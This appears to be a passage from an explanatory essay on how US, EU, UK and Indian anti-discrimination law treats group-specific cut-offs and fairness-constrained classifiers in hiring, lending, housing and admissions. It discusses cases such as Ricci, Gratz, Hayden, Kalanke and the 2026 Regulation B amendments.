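In an example from the National Academies, a Black applicant with a raw score of 283 and a white applicant with 327 could both receive a percentile score of 70, and the agency then treated them alike. Employers saw the percentiles but not the applicants' groups, which the agency had used to calculate them.

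Race-norming produces demographic parity. An agency that refers everyone at or above the 70th percentile of their own group refers the same share of each group, using a raw-score cut-off of 283 for Black applicants and 327 for white applicants. If the raw score ranks people within each group by how likely they are to do the job well, no other rule with the same referral rates picks better workers.

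The Justice Department objected in 1986 that race-norming was reverse discrimination, as the Los Angeles Times' *Adjusted Federal Employment Tests Stir Controversy* reported. A committee of the National Academy of Sciences then studied the test and in 1989 supported adjusting the scores. It argued that the test predicted job performance only modestly, so it screened out many people who would have done well, and that these mistakes affected minority workers more. The committee wanted able minority workers to have about the same chance of a referral as able majority workers, which is close to equal opportunity, the measure Hardt and colleagues proposed 27 years later.

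Congress was not persuaded by the committee's report and passed the ban two years later, with support from both parties. In December 1991, the U.S. Department of Labor issued a notice, *Policy on Selection and Referral Techniques for Employment and Training Programs*, telling the agencies and contractors it funded to stop using within-group scores and any other adjustment by race or ethnicity.

Section 703(l) has no exception for score adjustments made for good statistical reasons. *Personnel Selection, Placement, and Classification*, a course outline from Portland State University, explains that personnel psychologists distinguish between adjusting scores to reach a social goal and adjusting them because the same score predicts different performance in different groups. An adjustment of the second kind would make hiring more accurate even for an employer with no interest in fairness.

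Courts have been more lenient about sex, at least where physical differences matter. The FBI required male trainees to do 30 push-ups and female trainees 14, having set its standards so that about the same share of each sex would pass. Jay Bauer did 29 and lost his place. He sued, relying partly on section 703(l), and won at first. In *Bauer v. Lynch* (2016), a federal appeals court set that judgment aside, holding that an employer may use different fitness standards if they reflect physiological differences and are equally hard for men and women to meet. This is almost purely a group-specific cut-off, but the court's reasoning applies to few other cases. The court was comparing fitness relative to a person's body, and a predicted chance of success in an office job is not relative to the body in that way.

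Title VII doesn't define "employment related test", so it is less clear whether a machine-learning score counts as one. A scored online game looks like a test, more so than a model that ranks CVs. But an employer would gain little by showing that its score isn't a test, because the general ban on disparate treatment would still apply.

Software companies may be liable along with their customers, because Title VII's definition of an employer includes "any agent" of one. In 2024 a federal judge in California relied on such wording to let a job seeker, Derek Mobley, sue Workday, whose software screens applicants for other companies. In May 2025 the judge provisionally allowed the age claims, which allege disparate impact, to go ahead on behalf of other applicants aged 40 and over. The judge had dismissed Mobley's claims of intentional discrimination because he had alleged too little to show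 that Workday meant to discriminate. If a vendor's software used a separate cut-off for each race, the software itself would be evidence of that intent.

### Credit

The Equal Credit Opportunity Act applies to anyone who regularly extends credit, whatever their size. Section 1691 of the U.S. Code forbids discrimination in "any aspect of a credit transaction" based on race, colour, religion, national origin, sex, marital status or age, or because an applicant's income comes from public assistance, but it does not list disability.

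The detailed rules are in Regulation B, which the Consumer Financial Protection Bureau (CFPB) administers. Under § 1002.6, a creditor "shall not take a prohibited basis into account in any system" of judging creditworthiness, apart from listed exceptions. This prohibits considering the attribute, not just treating people worse because of it. A group-aware classifier therefore cannot use the attribute to set either the score or the cut-off. Lenders must also judge married and unmarried applicants "by the same standards". The CFPB amended Regulation B in 2026 to end liability for disparate impact, but left these bans in place.

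The ban on using race also prevents lenders from maximizing profit. In the credit data that Hardt and colleagues studied, the most profitable rule used a separate cut-off for each race. Regulation B forbids those cut-offs as well as the fair ones.

Lenders usually build their models without the protected attributes. Sharma (2026), in *Now You See Me Now You Don't*, describes this practice from inside the lending company Upstart. Lenders typically also remove features that look like proxies, which makes their predictions worse.

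Age is the main exception. A lender may use an applicant's age as a predictive variable if its scoring system is "demonstrably and statistically sound" and doesn't penalize applicants aged 62 or older for their age. It may also use separate scorecards, such as one for applicants under 30 and another for everyone else, each with the features that predict best for that age range. If the second card covers a wide range of ages, the CFPB doesn't regard the system as scoring age.

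This permission covers predicting repayment, not making fairness corrections. In the opening example, equal opportunity meant lowering the threshold for younger borrowers and raising it for older ones. Under Regulation B, the lender can't hold applicants aged 62 or older to a higher threshold, because it must treat them at least as favourably as younger applicants. It may offer better terms to people under 62 because of their age only through a special-purpose credit programme, which has its own conditions. If the older group had the low scores, the lender could help it freely, because any system may favour applicants aged 62 or older.

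### Housing

The Fair Housing Act of 1968 covers people who sell or rent out homes and companies that lend money to buy, build or repair them. It forbids them to discriminate by race, colour, religion, sex, national origin, disability or family status, which mainly means having children at home. It doesn't cover age. A mortgage lender has to obey both this statute and the Equal Credit Opportunity Act, so it can't discriminate by disability even though the credit statute doesn't mention it. Some small landlords are exempt, such as an owner who lives in a building with no more than four homes.

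The dispute over fair classifiers closely resembles an older case about housing. Starrett City, a huge apartment complex in Brooklyn, wanted to stay racially integrated and feared that white tenants would leave if their share fell too far. It therefore filled vacancies to maintain fixed proportions of 64% white, 22% Black and 8% Hispanic tenants. Black applicants waited much longer for an apartment than white applicants. In 1988, a federal appeals court ruled that the quotas violated the Fair Housing Act, even though Congress had passed the Act partly to promote integration.

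Starrett City's quotas restricted the group that was already worse off, whereas a fair classifier would normally help that group. This makes the case a weaker precedent than it first looks. But the statute protects "any person", so the people who would lose under a fair classifier could rely on the same words.

### Public bodies and the Constitution

The Equal Protection Clause of the US Constitution binds states, cities and their agencies, and courts hold the federal government to the same standard. The clause does not bind private lenders or employers. It lists no protected characteristics, but courts demand a stronger reason for using some characteristics than others.

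A public body that treats people differently by race must pass a very demanding test called strict scrutiny. It must have a compelling interest and use race no more than that interest requires. The University of Michigan once gave applicants from underrepresented minorities 20 extra points on a scale where 100 guaranteed admission, which had the same effect as lowering their cut-off by 20 points. The Supreme Court struck this down in *Gratz v. Bollinger* (2003).

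At the time, the Court still let universities weigh race as one factor in an individual review. It ended that in *Students for Fair Admissions v. Harvard* (2023), when it struck down the admissions programmes of Harvard and the University of North Carolina. Harvard is private, but it takes federal money, and Title VI of the Civil Rights Act forbids recipients to discriminate by race, colour or national origin. The Court applies the constitutional standard to them.

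The majority held that the universities' goals, such as training future leaders, were too vague for a court to measure. It also held that race counted against some applicants, since places are limited; a lower court had found that Harvard's programme reduced the number of Asian Americans it admitted by 11.1%. It objected that the programmes relied on the stereotype that people of one race bring something in common, and that they had no end date. Chief Justice Roberts wrote, "Eliminating racial discrimination means eliminating all of it." Universities may still consider what an applicant writes about how race has affected their life, provided they judge the person's own experience or character.

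A fair classifier would do better than Harvard on two of these points. Equal opportunity is a precise target, and anyone can check whether a rule meets it. It also has a natural end, because the cut-offs converge once the scores no longer produce a gap. I doubt this would make it lawful, because the Court also rejected using race until the numbers reach a desired level, and it has long called outright racial balancing unconstitutional. Demographic parity by race is racial balancing. Equal opportunity is a little further from that, because it compares only people who would succeed, but it still holds some people to a higher standard because of their race.

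Courts are public bodies, so the same test would apply to the bail rules that Corbett-Davies and colleagues derived. To equalize detention rates, courts would have to jail white defendants at risk levels at which they would release Black defendants.

The Constitution is less strict about sex, but a statistical difference alone does not justify treating men and women differently. Oklahoma used to let women buy weak beer at 18 but men only at 21. It defended the rule with figures showing that police arrested 2% of men aged 18 to 20 for drunk driving but only 0.18% of women that age. In *Craig v. Boren* (1976) the Supreme Court found the link between sex and drunk driving too weak, since the rule penalized all young men for the conduct of one in fifty. For age and disability, the Constitution requires only that a public body have a rational reason for treating people differently. Evening out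 error rates would probably qualify, though statutes may still forbid it.

### Direct discrimination in the EU and the UK

Under the EU's Racial Equality Directive of 2000, direct discrimination occurs when a person "is treated less favourably than another is, has been or would be treated" in a comparable situation on grounds of racial or ethnic origin. The EU directives on sex, age and other characteristics use nearly the same words. In the UK, Part 2 of the Equality Act 2010 defines direct discrimination as treating someone worse than others are or would be treated "because of a protected characteristic".

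The applicant from A can easily show less favourable treatment, because they were refused a loan. *Unlawful Proxy Discrimination* (Weerts, Kelly-Lyth and colleagues, 2024) suggests that a worse algorithmic score is the most likely form of such treatment when software makes the decision. A comparable applicant who was treated better is also easy to find, because the lender's own model rates the approved applicant from B as equally likely to repay.

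If there is no real person to compare themselves with, a claimant can use a hypothetical one. *Counterfactual fairness*, a study of a court case about a food-delivery platform, notes that the judge relied on a definition of discrimination that includes a hypothetical comparison. The platform's algorithm ranked riders and marked them down for missing shifts. The company adjusted the ranking for accidents at work and technical faults, but not for other reasons for absence. The court treated the algorithm's failure to account for those reasons as the company's choice.

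The last element is a causal link between the treatment and the characteristic. Weerts and colleagues conclude from the cases that the characteristic must have a significant influence on the outcome, though it doesn't have to be the only cause or even the main one. For the two applicants who score 0.5, the characteristic alone explains why they get different decisions. An applicant from A who scores 0.2 would fail under either cut-off, and so has a much weaker complaint.

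US law would also require that the lender discriminated on purpose, while European law does not. This requirement makes a large difference for models that pick up bias by accident, but none for a group-aware classifier, because its designer has chosen to sort people by group.

### Why good motives are no excuse

British courts have ruled against policies that amounted to different cut-offs for each sex. Eastleigh's public swimming pool let people in free once they reached the state pension age, which was then 60 for women and 65 for men. When Mr and Mrs James went swimming, both aged 61, she got in free and he had to pay. The council only wanted to help pensioners, but the House of Lords decided in 1990 that it had discriminated against Mr James, because he would have got in free but for his sex. Birmingham had more grammar-school places for boys than for girls, so girls needed a higher mark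 in the entrance exam. The Lords also found against Birmingham, although the city had no wish to disadvantage girls.

In the JFS case of 2009, the UK Supreme Court ruled against a Jewish school that gave priority to children whose mothers were Jewish by descent or by a recognised conversion. Several of the judges stressed that nobody involved was racist in the ordinary sense. The school's reason was religious, but the court decided the case on the criterion the school used, which was partly one of ethnic origin.

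The lender also cannot argue that its correction does more good than harm. A company can justify indirect discrimination by showing that its practice is a proportionate way to reach a legitimate aim, while direct discrimination has only a few narrow exceptions. *Price discrimination, algorithmic decision-making, and European non-discrimination law* describes this as the main practical difference between the two. One exception is for jobs that genuinely require a certain characteristic. Kelly-Lyth (2023), in *Algorithmic discrimination at work*, calls that a high bar. Separate exceptions let employers take some steps to help disadvantaged groups.

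There is a serious case against applying the ban this evenly. *Protected Grounds and the System of Non-Discrimination Law* (2025) explains why legislators single out certain characteristics. They suspect that decisions on such grounds are irrational and unfair, want to protect vulnerable groups, and know that a history of exclusion can taint the way people decide. A correction that favours a disadvantaged group, and provably loses as little accuracy as possible, raises none of these concerns very strongly. Defenders of the even-handed rule can reply that an individual applicant from A did nothing to cause B's lower scores and may be poor or unlucky in ways the model doesn't record. A flat ban is also much easier to enforce than one that requires judges to sort good uses of race from bad ones. The choice depends on whether discrimination law exists to protect individuals from classification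 or groups from disadvantage, and the statutes were mostly written to do some of both.

### A dilemma for European employers

*Directly Discriminatory Algorithms* (Adams-Prassl, Binns and Kelly-Lyth, 2023) argues that some common kinds of algorithmic bias are direct discrimination. Until recently, most European lawyers had assumed that biased algorithms were a matter for indirect discrimination. Kelly-Lyth gives the example of a hiring model trained on the decisions of biased managers, which learns to score applicants higher for traits of the group those managers favoured. She argues that if a manager with an unconscious bias discriminates directly, so does software that has learned the same bias. The employer would be liable regardless of anyone's state of mind, just as it would be if its staff deducted five points by hand from everyone who had attended a girls' school.

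If this is right, women can sue an employer for leaving such a model alone, and men can sue if the employer corrects it with a lower cut-off for women. Even under the less strict rules on indirect discrimination, Kelly-Lyth thinks employers arguably have to make reasonable efforts to remove bias, but direct discrimination law forbids the method that removes it with the least loss of accuracy. The employer would instead have to repair the model itself, with better training data or a fairer measure of good work, which is usually slower and more expensive.

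The argument is not generally accepted, and it is hard to tell whether a model's predictions reflect prejudice or a real difference in performance. Kelly-Lyth's own example is a sales job in which clients prefer men, so a model that predicts sales accurately would partly be predicting sex.

Some corrections avoid the problem by never using the group. *Unequal Uncertainty* (2025) looks at systems that make no automatic decision, or show a warning, when the model's prediction for a person is uncertain. Although these cases may come disproportionately from one group, the paper concludes that such a system probably does not discriminate directly under UK law, because uncertainty is too loosely tied to any protected characteristic, but that it could discriminate indirectly.

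### Age and disability

UK law provides a general defence to direct discrimination only for age. The decision-maker must show that the treatment is "a proportionate means of achieving a legitimate aim". EU law has a similar rule for age discrimination at work. A lender or employer that uses separate cut-offs for young and old people could therefore try to justify them.

An employer would need evidence to justify deciding by age. A British university that made its academics retire at a fixed age told an employment tribunal that the policy served five aims, and the tribunal accepted four as legitimate, including equality and diversity. According to HelpAge International, the university still lost because it could not show that the policy achieved much, and the tribunal wanted a policy with such a severe effect on people to be extremely effective.

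Fair classifiers are unusual because their benefits and drawbacks are easy to measure. In the lending example, the two cut-offs close a gap of 14 points and add about 0.3 points of error. A challenger could object that a blind rule could also close the gap, without applying a different standard to anyone because of their age. The lender could answer that the best blind rule adds 2.6 points of error and turns away some of its safest customers. A court doesn't have to accept that answer, but a proportionality test requires this kind of comparison.

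Under the UK rule, a person without a disability can't complain that someone treated disabled people better. An employer may therefore use a lower cut-off for disabled applicants, but would need to rely on an exception to do the same for women or an ethnic minority.

### Who the rules bind, and the gaps between them

The table leaves out special exceptions and the laws of individual US states and EU countries, which often go further.

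| Rule | Who it binds | Characteristics | Where separate cut-offs may be lawful |
|---|---|---|---|
| Title VII | Employers with 15 or more staff, employment agencies, unions | Race, colour, religion, sex, national origin | Fitness tests that differ by sex |
| Equal Credit Opportunity Act | Creditors | The same, plus marital status, age and public assistance | In favour of people aged 62 or older |
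| Fair Housing Act | Most sellers and landlords, mortgage lenders | Race, colour, religion, sex, national origin, disability, family status | Characteristics not listed, such as age |
| US Constitution | Public bodies | Any, with the strictest test for race | Age and disability, with a rational reason |
| EU equality directives | Employers; for ethnicity and sex, also most providers of goods and services | Ethnicity, sex, religion, disability, age, sexual orientation | Age, if proportionate |
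| UK Equality Act | Employers, service providers, schools, public bodies | Nine, including age, disability, race and sex | Age, if proportionate; in favour of disabled people |

Some of the gaps are accidents of drafting. The US federal law on hotels and restaurants covers race but not sex. The EU's general equality directives cover age, religion, disability and sexual orientation only in matters of work, so whether a landlord may apply a different standard to younger tenants depends on national law. The Legal Action Group's *Introduction and statutory machinery* notes that UK law protects married people and civil partners only in matters of work.

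Other gaps are deliberate. The US statute on age discrimination at work protects people aged 40 and over, and in 2004 the Supreme Court held that it lets employers favour older workers over younger ones. So a US employer could lower its cut-off for applicants over 60 without breaking that statute, but in Europe the younger applicants could demand a justification.

Many characteristics are on none of these lists, so a university could usually set a lower cut-off for applicants from rural schools, or a bank for people who grew up in care, without directly discriminating against anyone else. The European Convention on Human Rights has an open list of grounds, but it binds states and lets them justify a difference in treatment. Its court demands much stronger reasons for differences by ethnicity, sex or sexual orientation than for most others.

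The bans apply to how people are treated, so they do not rule out using group data for measurement. An auditor who compares approval rates by race after the lender has made its decisions treats no applicant worse than another.

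## Exceptions, and whether blind classifiers escape the ban

Researchers who build blind fair classifiers usually argue that anti-discrimination law forbids a lender from using an applicant's group as an input to a decision, and that a blind classifier complies because it uses only the other features. They conclude that a lender may train a blind classifier to approve similar shares of each group, even though it may not give each group its own cut-off. Lipton and colleagues found this reasoning behind a family of methods they call "disparate learning processes".

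The law permits some direct uses of the sensitive attribute, such as in certain affirmative-action plans. A blind classifier doesn't take the attribute as an input, but it can still infer it from other data. Leaving the attribute out also doesn't guarantee that a classifier is legal, because courts consider why a decision-maker adopted a rule as well as which inputs it uses.

### Treating people by their apparent group

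When the features determine the group exactly, a blind classifier can copy any group-aware one. Lipton and colleagues argue that the copy should be "no less legally suspect" than the original. The US Supreme Court took that view of a voting rule in *Guinn v. United States* (1915), striking it down even though it never mentioned race. Oklahoma had introduced a literacy test for voters in 1910 but exempted anyone whose ancestors could vote on 1 January 1866, when few Black Americans could.

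Features usually reveal the group only in part, which may make it harder to show that a classifier is using them to infer the group. In the two-group lending example, it would be easy to show. The best blind rule refuses about 35 of every 1,000 applicants only because their high scores reveal their group. The lender can't justify these refusals by risk, since it lends to people with much lower scores.

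People whose features make them look like members of another group may have a claim too, at least in Europe. A Bulgarian electricity company put the meters in a mostly Roma district six or seven metres up, instead of at the usual 1.7 metres, because it suspected the residents of tampering. A shopkeeper who was not Roma complained, and in 2015 the EU's Court of Justice accepted that she could. It said the practice would be direct discrimination if the company had adopted it for reasons connected with ethnic origin. A short-haired woman is in a similar position if a blind hiring model marks her down for looking like a man.

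### Removing proxies and exploiting them

Sharma describes a method that uses the sensitive attribute in training to make a classifier rely less on group membership. It first looks for features that reveal a group, flagging a feature if some range of its values is much more common among members than among everyone else. Suppose the lender requires the range to be at least 19 times as common among members. If the group makes up half of all applicants, the method flags a feature when at least 95% of the applicants in some range are members. If the group makes up 3% of applicants, about 37% is enough.

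The method then trains a correction that makes the feature less revealing. A lender might trim the length of a person's credit history so that it no longer reveals who is old but still helps to predict repayment. The lender uses the sensitive attribute to find the proxies and train the correction, but never at decision time. Many lenders currently handle proxies by judgement, sorting features into green, yellow and red lists, and they complain that regulators offer no concrete guidance.

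A lender that trains for equal approval rates wants its model to pick up signals of group membership, whereas Sharma's lender wants to suppress them. A court that banned all use of the attribute in training would ban the best tools for detecting proxies along with the methods that exploit them. A court is more likely to ask what the lender used the attribute for.

### Ricci v. DeStefano

Defenders of blind fair classifiers rely on a distinction from *Ricci v. DeStefano* (2009) between designing a fair test and changing people's results. In 2003 the city of New Haven, Connecticut, held exams for promotion in its fire department. On the exam for lieutenant, 25 of 43 white candidates passed, but only 6 of 19 Black and 3 of 15 Hispanic candidates did. Under the city's rules, all eight vacant posts would have gone to white candidates. The city feared a disparate-impact lawsuit and threw out the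 results. Seventeen white firefighters and one Hispanic firefighter sued.

The Supreme Court ruled for them five to four. It held that an employer may discard results because of race only if it has "a strong basis in evidence" that it would otherwise be liable for disparate impact. New Haven lacked that evidence because the exam was relevant to the job and nobody had shown that the city had turned down an equally good alternative with a smaller racial gap.

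The majority added that before giving a test, an employer may still consider how to design it so that everyone has a fair opportunity regardless of race. New Haven's consultants had deliberately questioned a disproportionate number of minority firefighters when working out what the exam should cover, and two-thirds of the examiners on the oral panels came from minorities. The Court didn't object to either step.

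On this reading, training a classifier is test design, while setting each applicant's cut-off by race changes individual results. Lipton and colleagues, despite their criticisms, agree that training-only methods fit the ruling well in this respect. Timing mattered to the Court because the firefighters had relied on the exam. Frank Ricci, who has dyslexia, spent more than $1,000 on study materials and studied for up to 13 hours a day. Credit applicants don't study for a lender's model, and a lender that retrains its model for future applicants takes nothing away from past ones.

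The analogy is imperfect because New Haven's consultants tried to make the questions relevant and the examiners impartial, then accepted whatever pass rates resulted. A fairness constraint adjusts the rule until the pass rates match. A closer parallel is a 1984 legal settlement over an insurance licensing exam in Illinois. The Educational Testing Service, which wrote the exam, agreed to prefer questions that Black and white candidates answered correctly at rates within 15 percentage points of each other. Its president later called the settlement a mistake, since a question can show a large gap because it measures real knowledge that the groups have had unequal chances to acquire.

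### Neutral rules chosen for their effect on groups

A police exam in Nassau County, New York, is the nearest precedent for a blind fair classifier. More than 25,000 people took the exam in 1994. The designers then compared ways of scoring it and kept 9 of its 25 parts, a combination that predicted job performance and narrowed the racial gap. They used the candidates' race to choose which parts to count, then scored everyone the same way. In machine-learning terms, they selected features under a fairness constraint and produced a blind rule.

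White and Latino applicants sued and lost in *Hayden v. County of Nassau* (1999). A federal appeals court held that wanting to reduce an exam's discriminatory effect is not the same as intending to discriminate. It also found no breach of section 703(l), the ban on adjusting test scores by race, because the county had used the same scoring and the same cut-off for every candidate. The precedent has since lost some force, because the trial judge in *Ricci* relied on it to rule for New Haven and the Supreme Court reversed that ruling.

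Critics can point to the Supreme Court's test for neutral rules under the Constitution. In *Personnel Administrator v. Feeney* (1979), the Court upheld a Massachusetts law that favoured veterans for state jobs, although nearly all veterans were men. The Court said that a neutral rule is discriminatory if the state adopted it "because of," not merely "in spite of," its effect on a group. A fairness constraint seems to fit that description, because it is chosen for its effect on groups.

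Lower courts have nonetheless been reluctant to strike down neutral rules with this kind of aim. Thomas Jefferson High School, a selective public school in Virginia, dropped its entrance exam in 2020 and guaranteed places to the best pupils from every local middle school, partly to admit more Black and Hispanic pupils. Asian Americans' share of offers fell from 73% to 54%. A trial judge found the new policy unconstitutional, but an appeals court disagreed in 2023, and the Supreme Court declined to hear the case in 2024, with two justices dissenting. But the school's rule was much cruder than a fairness constraint. Nobody fitted it to racial data, and good grades are an ordinary reason to admit a pupil.

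### The scholarly debate

Pauline Kim, a law professor at Washington University in St. Louis, argues in *Race-Aware Algorithms* (2022) that not every use of race in building a model is affirmative action. Some uses only remove an unfairness that the designer would otherwise have introduced. For example, an employer might find that its model predicts badly for Black applicants because the training data include few of them, and collect more data about them. Nobody is entitled to benefit from the earlier model's errors, so in Kim's view the employer has not given anyone a preference and needs no special justification. She reads *Ricci* narrowly, as a case about people who lost results they had already earned.

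Deborah Hellman of the University of Virginia goes further in *Measuring Algorithmic Fairness* (2020), arguing that the law is less of an obstacle than designers assume, even when a model takes race as an input. Suppose a feature predicts reoffending well in one racial group and badly in another. A model that knows each person's race can weight the feature correctly for each group, which makes the predictions more accurate and can reduce unfair errors. Courts already accept some uses of race as information, for example when police look for a suspect whose race a witness has described.

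The law leaves the most room for Hellman's argument where only the Constitution applies, as in criminal justice. It leaves little room in credit, where Regulation B bars scoring systems from using race, or in employment, where the Supreme Court rejected a similar argument in the Los Angeles pension case.

Other scholars concede that fair algorithms are a form of affirmative action and ask whether they meet the legal conditions for it. Jason Bent, in *Is Algorithmic Affirmative Action Legal?* (2020), concludes that some do. He thinks the cases that permit voluntary affirmative action plans by employers still apply after *Ricci*, and that a fairness constraint can satisfy them without altering anyone's test score. Daniel Ho and Alice Xiang, in *Affirmative Algorithms* (2020), warned that the university admissions cases were a poor legal basis for such algorithms, because they forbade mechanical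 points for race and algorithms are mechanical. They preferred the cases on government contracts, which let a public body favour a minority to make up for discrimination it took part in, if it has evidence of how much harm resulted. A city could then correct its model to the extent that its own past conduct had distorted the data.

The Supreme Court's 2023 decision against Harvard, which came after both articles, ended the admissions exception that Ho and Xiang had distrusted. It left remedies for specific, proven discrimination as one of the few grounds for using race. That supports their advice, but the standard is hard for a lender to meet because most lenders don't know how much of the gap in their data comes from their own past decisions.

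At the other extreme, some people regard any adjustment made for racial reasons as unlawful, however indirect. Justice Scalia wrote in *Ricci* that the law on disparate impact itself places "a racial thumb on the scales", because it makes employers change their practices in response to racial outcomes. For someone the model refuses, it makes no difference whether the designer pursued a racial target through cut-offs or through the weights on other features. The Harvard majority gave this position some support by repeating an old maxim that no one may do indirectly what the Constitution forbids directly.

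The objection is persuasive when a feature affects the decision only because it reveals the group, as hair length did in the hiring example. It is much less persuasive against a correction that the designer could defend without mentioning any group, such as removing a feature that adds no accuracy or replacing labels that record a manager's prejudice. Most actual fairness constraints fall between these cases, shifting the weights on many relevant features at once. A lender is in the best position if it can show that each feature still predicts repayment in roughly the way the model uses it.

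### Affirmative-action plans in US employment

US employers may take race or sex into account directly under a voluntary affirmative-action plan. In the 1970s, only 5 of the 273 skilled craft workers at a Kaiser Aluminum plant in Louisiana were Black, although Black people made up 39% of the local workforce. The company and the union set up a training programme and reserved half of its places for Black workers. Brian Weber, a white worker with more seniority than some of the Black trainees, sued under Title VII. The Supreme Court upheld the plan in *United Steelworkers v. Weber* (1979). The plan was temporary, aimed to end an old pattern of segregation and left half of the places open to white workers, and no white worker lost a job because of it.

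In *Johnson v. Transportation Agency* (1987), the Court extended this to sex. Santa Clara County in California had no women in its 238 skilled craft posts. It promoted Diane Joyce, who had scored 73 in an interview, over Paul Johnson, who had scored 75. Both had passed the cut-off of 70, and sex was one of several factors in the decision.

These cases don't clearly permit group-specific cut-offs in hiring, because Congress banned such cut-offs four years later in section 703(l). The same statute leaves alone affirmative action that is "in accordance with the law", so scholars like Bent can argue that the ban and affirmative action can coexist. In 1992, for example, one appeals court let San Francisco treat police exam scores within a fixed band as equal, because the exam couldn't reliably tell them apart, and consider race among other things when choosing within the band. A racial preference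 within a band has much the same effect as giving the groups slightly different cut-offs.

*Weber* and *Johnson* remain binding on lower courts, but an employer would take a risk by relying on them now. The Court that decided the Harvard case reads anti-discrimination statutes more literally than the Court that decided *Weber*, which put the spirit of Title VII above its wording.

### Positive action in Europe

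European law calls such measures positive action. In *Kalanke* (1995), the EU's Court of Justice rejected a rule in the German state of Bremen that automatically preferred women over equally qualified men in departments with too few women. In *Marschall* (1997), it accepted a nearly identical rule from another German state because that rule let an employer choose the man if reasons specific to him outweighed the preference for women. In *Abrahamsson* (2000), it rejected a Swedish rule that let universities appoint a qualified woman over a better-qualified man.

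A lower cut-off for women in hiring would fail because it applies automatically and because it selects women who score lower on the employer's own model than some rejected men. *Marschall* allows a preference only between equally qualified candidates, and scores with several decimal places almost never tie.

Employers also can't make candidates equally qualified by ignoring the differences between them. The UK's Equality Act lets an employer prefer someone from an under-represented group who is "as qualified as" a rival. Cheshire Police treated all 127 candidates who had passed an interview as equally qualified, then gave priority to under-represented groups. Matthew Furlong, a white heterosexual man whom the force had rejected, won his case in 2019 because the tribunal found that the candidates were not equally qualified.

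*The Neutrality Fallacy* (Hilde Weerts and coauthors, 2024) argues that these strict tests often don't apply to fair machine learning, because calling a correction positive action assumes that the uncorrected model was neutral. If the model had learned to discriminate, correcting it is how the employer obeys the law, so the employer needs no exception. This argument works well for a model that copied biased managers, but it doesn't help the lender in the two-group example, whose scores are accurate in both groups. Anyone who called the lender's original model discriminatory would also have to object to the way the groups' circumstances differ.

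### Special-purpose credit programmes

The US Equal Credit Opportunity Act has its own exception for special-purpose credit programmes, which serve people with particular needs. Refusing someone a loan under such a programme doesn't count as discrimination. Government schemes, nonprofit lenders and for-profit lenders that follow the CFPB's standards all qualify. Until 2026, a for-profit lender could limit a programme to, say, Black or female borrowers if it had a written plan and showed that those borrowers would probably not get such credit on its usual terms.

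This exception could let a lender make one of the two cut-off changes that a group-aware classifier makes. In the two-group example, the lender could keep its ordinary cut-off of 0.5 and offer a programme to people in group B who score between 0.4 and 0.5. That would achieve equal opportunity with slightly more errors than the best fair rule, which also raises the cut-off for group A, a change that no special programme would allow.

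The CFPB's final rule, *Equal Credit Opportunity Act (Regulation B)* (2026), closed this route for most lenders. For-profit programmes may no longer use race, colour, national origin or sex to decide who is eligible. They may still use religion, age, marital status or income from public assistance, but only with evidence that each borrower would otherwise have been denied the loan because of that characteristic. A statistical model can hardly supply such evidence, because it estimates how groups fare on average. Law360's *CFPB Scraps 'Outdated' Credit Access Program Guidelines* reported that the agency later withdrew its 2020 advice on setting up such programmes.

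Opponents say the CFPB has abolished something Congress created. The statute tells the agency to set standards for these programmes, so the dispute is over whether a complete ban on the most common kinds counts as a standard. Nonprofit and government programmes can still select by race or sex under Regulation B, though a government programme must also satisfy the Constitution.

### Reserved places in India

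Indian law requires different cut-offs in some settings. The constitution allows the state to reserve places in universities and public jobs, and central universities must do so by statute. The main beneficiaries are the Scheduled Castes, whom other Hindus once treated as untouchable; the Scheduled Tribes; and a large category called Other Backward Classes. Since 2019 there have also been places for poor people outside these groups.

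About 250,000 candidates a year qualify through the JEE Main exam to compete for places at the Indian Institutes of Technology. These were the cut-offs in 2025.

| Category | Share of qualifying places | Lowest qualifying percentile |
|---|---|---|
| Open to everyone | 40.5% | 93.1 |
| Economically weaker sections | 10% | 80.4 |
| Other Backward Classes | 27% | 79.4 |
| Scheduled Castes | 15% | 61.2 |
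| Scheduled Tribes | 7.5% | 47.9 |

Officials set each category's share, which determines the cut-offs. The highest scorers within each category qualify, as they do under the most accurate fair rules. But the aim differs from that of the fairness measures in machine learning, because the quotas roughly match (or fall below) each group's share of the population, regardless of its share of the applicants or of those who would succeed.

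India's reservation system depends on knowing everyone's group at decision time, so the state issues certificates of caste and tribe. Families in the Other Backward Classes who earn more than 800,000 rupees a year (about $9,000) generally lose their eligibility, because the courts worried that the best-off members would take most of the places. In 2024 the Supreme Court let states divide the Scheduled Castes into smaller groups for a similar reason. Designers face the same problem when they choose the groups for a fair classifier, because a single cut-off for a varied group mainly helps those who were already close to it.

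Indian judges have come to regard reservation as part of equality instead of an exception to it. The US Supreme Court rejected that idea in the Harvard case, though both constitutions promise equal protection of the laws in nearly the same words.

### The change in US federal policy

For decades, US lenders and employers risked a disparate treatment claim if they used race directly, and a disparate impact claim if they ignored it and their model rejected Black applicants much more often than others. A blind model trained to narrow that gap looked like the safest choice. Since 2025, the federal government has been removing the risk of disparate impact claims.

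In April 2025, President Trump's Executive Order 14281, *Restoring Equality of Opportunity and Meritocracy* (Federal Register, 2025), made it US policy to eliminate disparate-impact liability "to the maximum degree possible". Agencies must give such cases low priority and review those already under way. But an executive order can't repeal a statute, and Title VII has expressly covered disparate impact since 1991, so workers can still sue employers themselves.

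In July 2025 the Justice Department issued guidance warning organisations that receive federal money against using proxies, which are neutral criteria chosen because they correlate with a protected characteristic. An organisation might, for example, recruit in particular areas because of their racial make-up. National Law Review's *DOJ Releases Updated Guidance on Unlawful Discrimination* (2025) points out that the guidance calls its contents "non-binding suggestions". However, an organisation that ignores them may lose its funding if the department sues and wins.

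In its new Regulation B, published on 22 April 2026 and effective 21 July, the CFPB went further and stated that the Equal Credit Opportunity Act does not cover disparate impact. It argued that the statute, unlike Title VII and the Fair Housing Act, has no wording about effects. The agency received about 64,500 comments, most of them opposed, and adopted its proposal unchanged.

The amended commentary also affects blind classifiers. It permits neutral criteria unless they serve as proxies that a lender designs or applies "with the intention of advantaging or disadvantaging individuals based on protected characteristics". Because this includes advantaging, it arguably covers a lender that trains a model to approve more Black applicants if the model does so by picking up signals of race, even if it never uses race itself at decision time. It probably doesn't cover a lender that only drops a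 feature that adds nothing to its predictions.

Lenders have also lost a defence. Under *Ricci*, an employer may make a race-conscious change if it has strong evidence that it would otherwise be liable for disparate impact. If the credit statute creates no such liability, a lender that faces only that statute cannot have that evidence. It would need another reason for its fairness constraint, and the most obvious one, helping a particular group, sounds like the intention that the commentary forbids.

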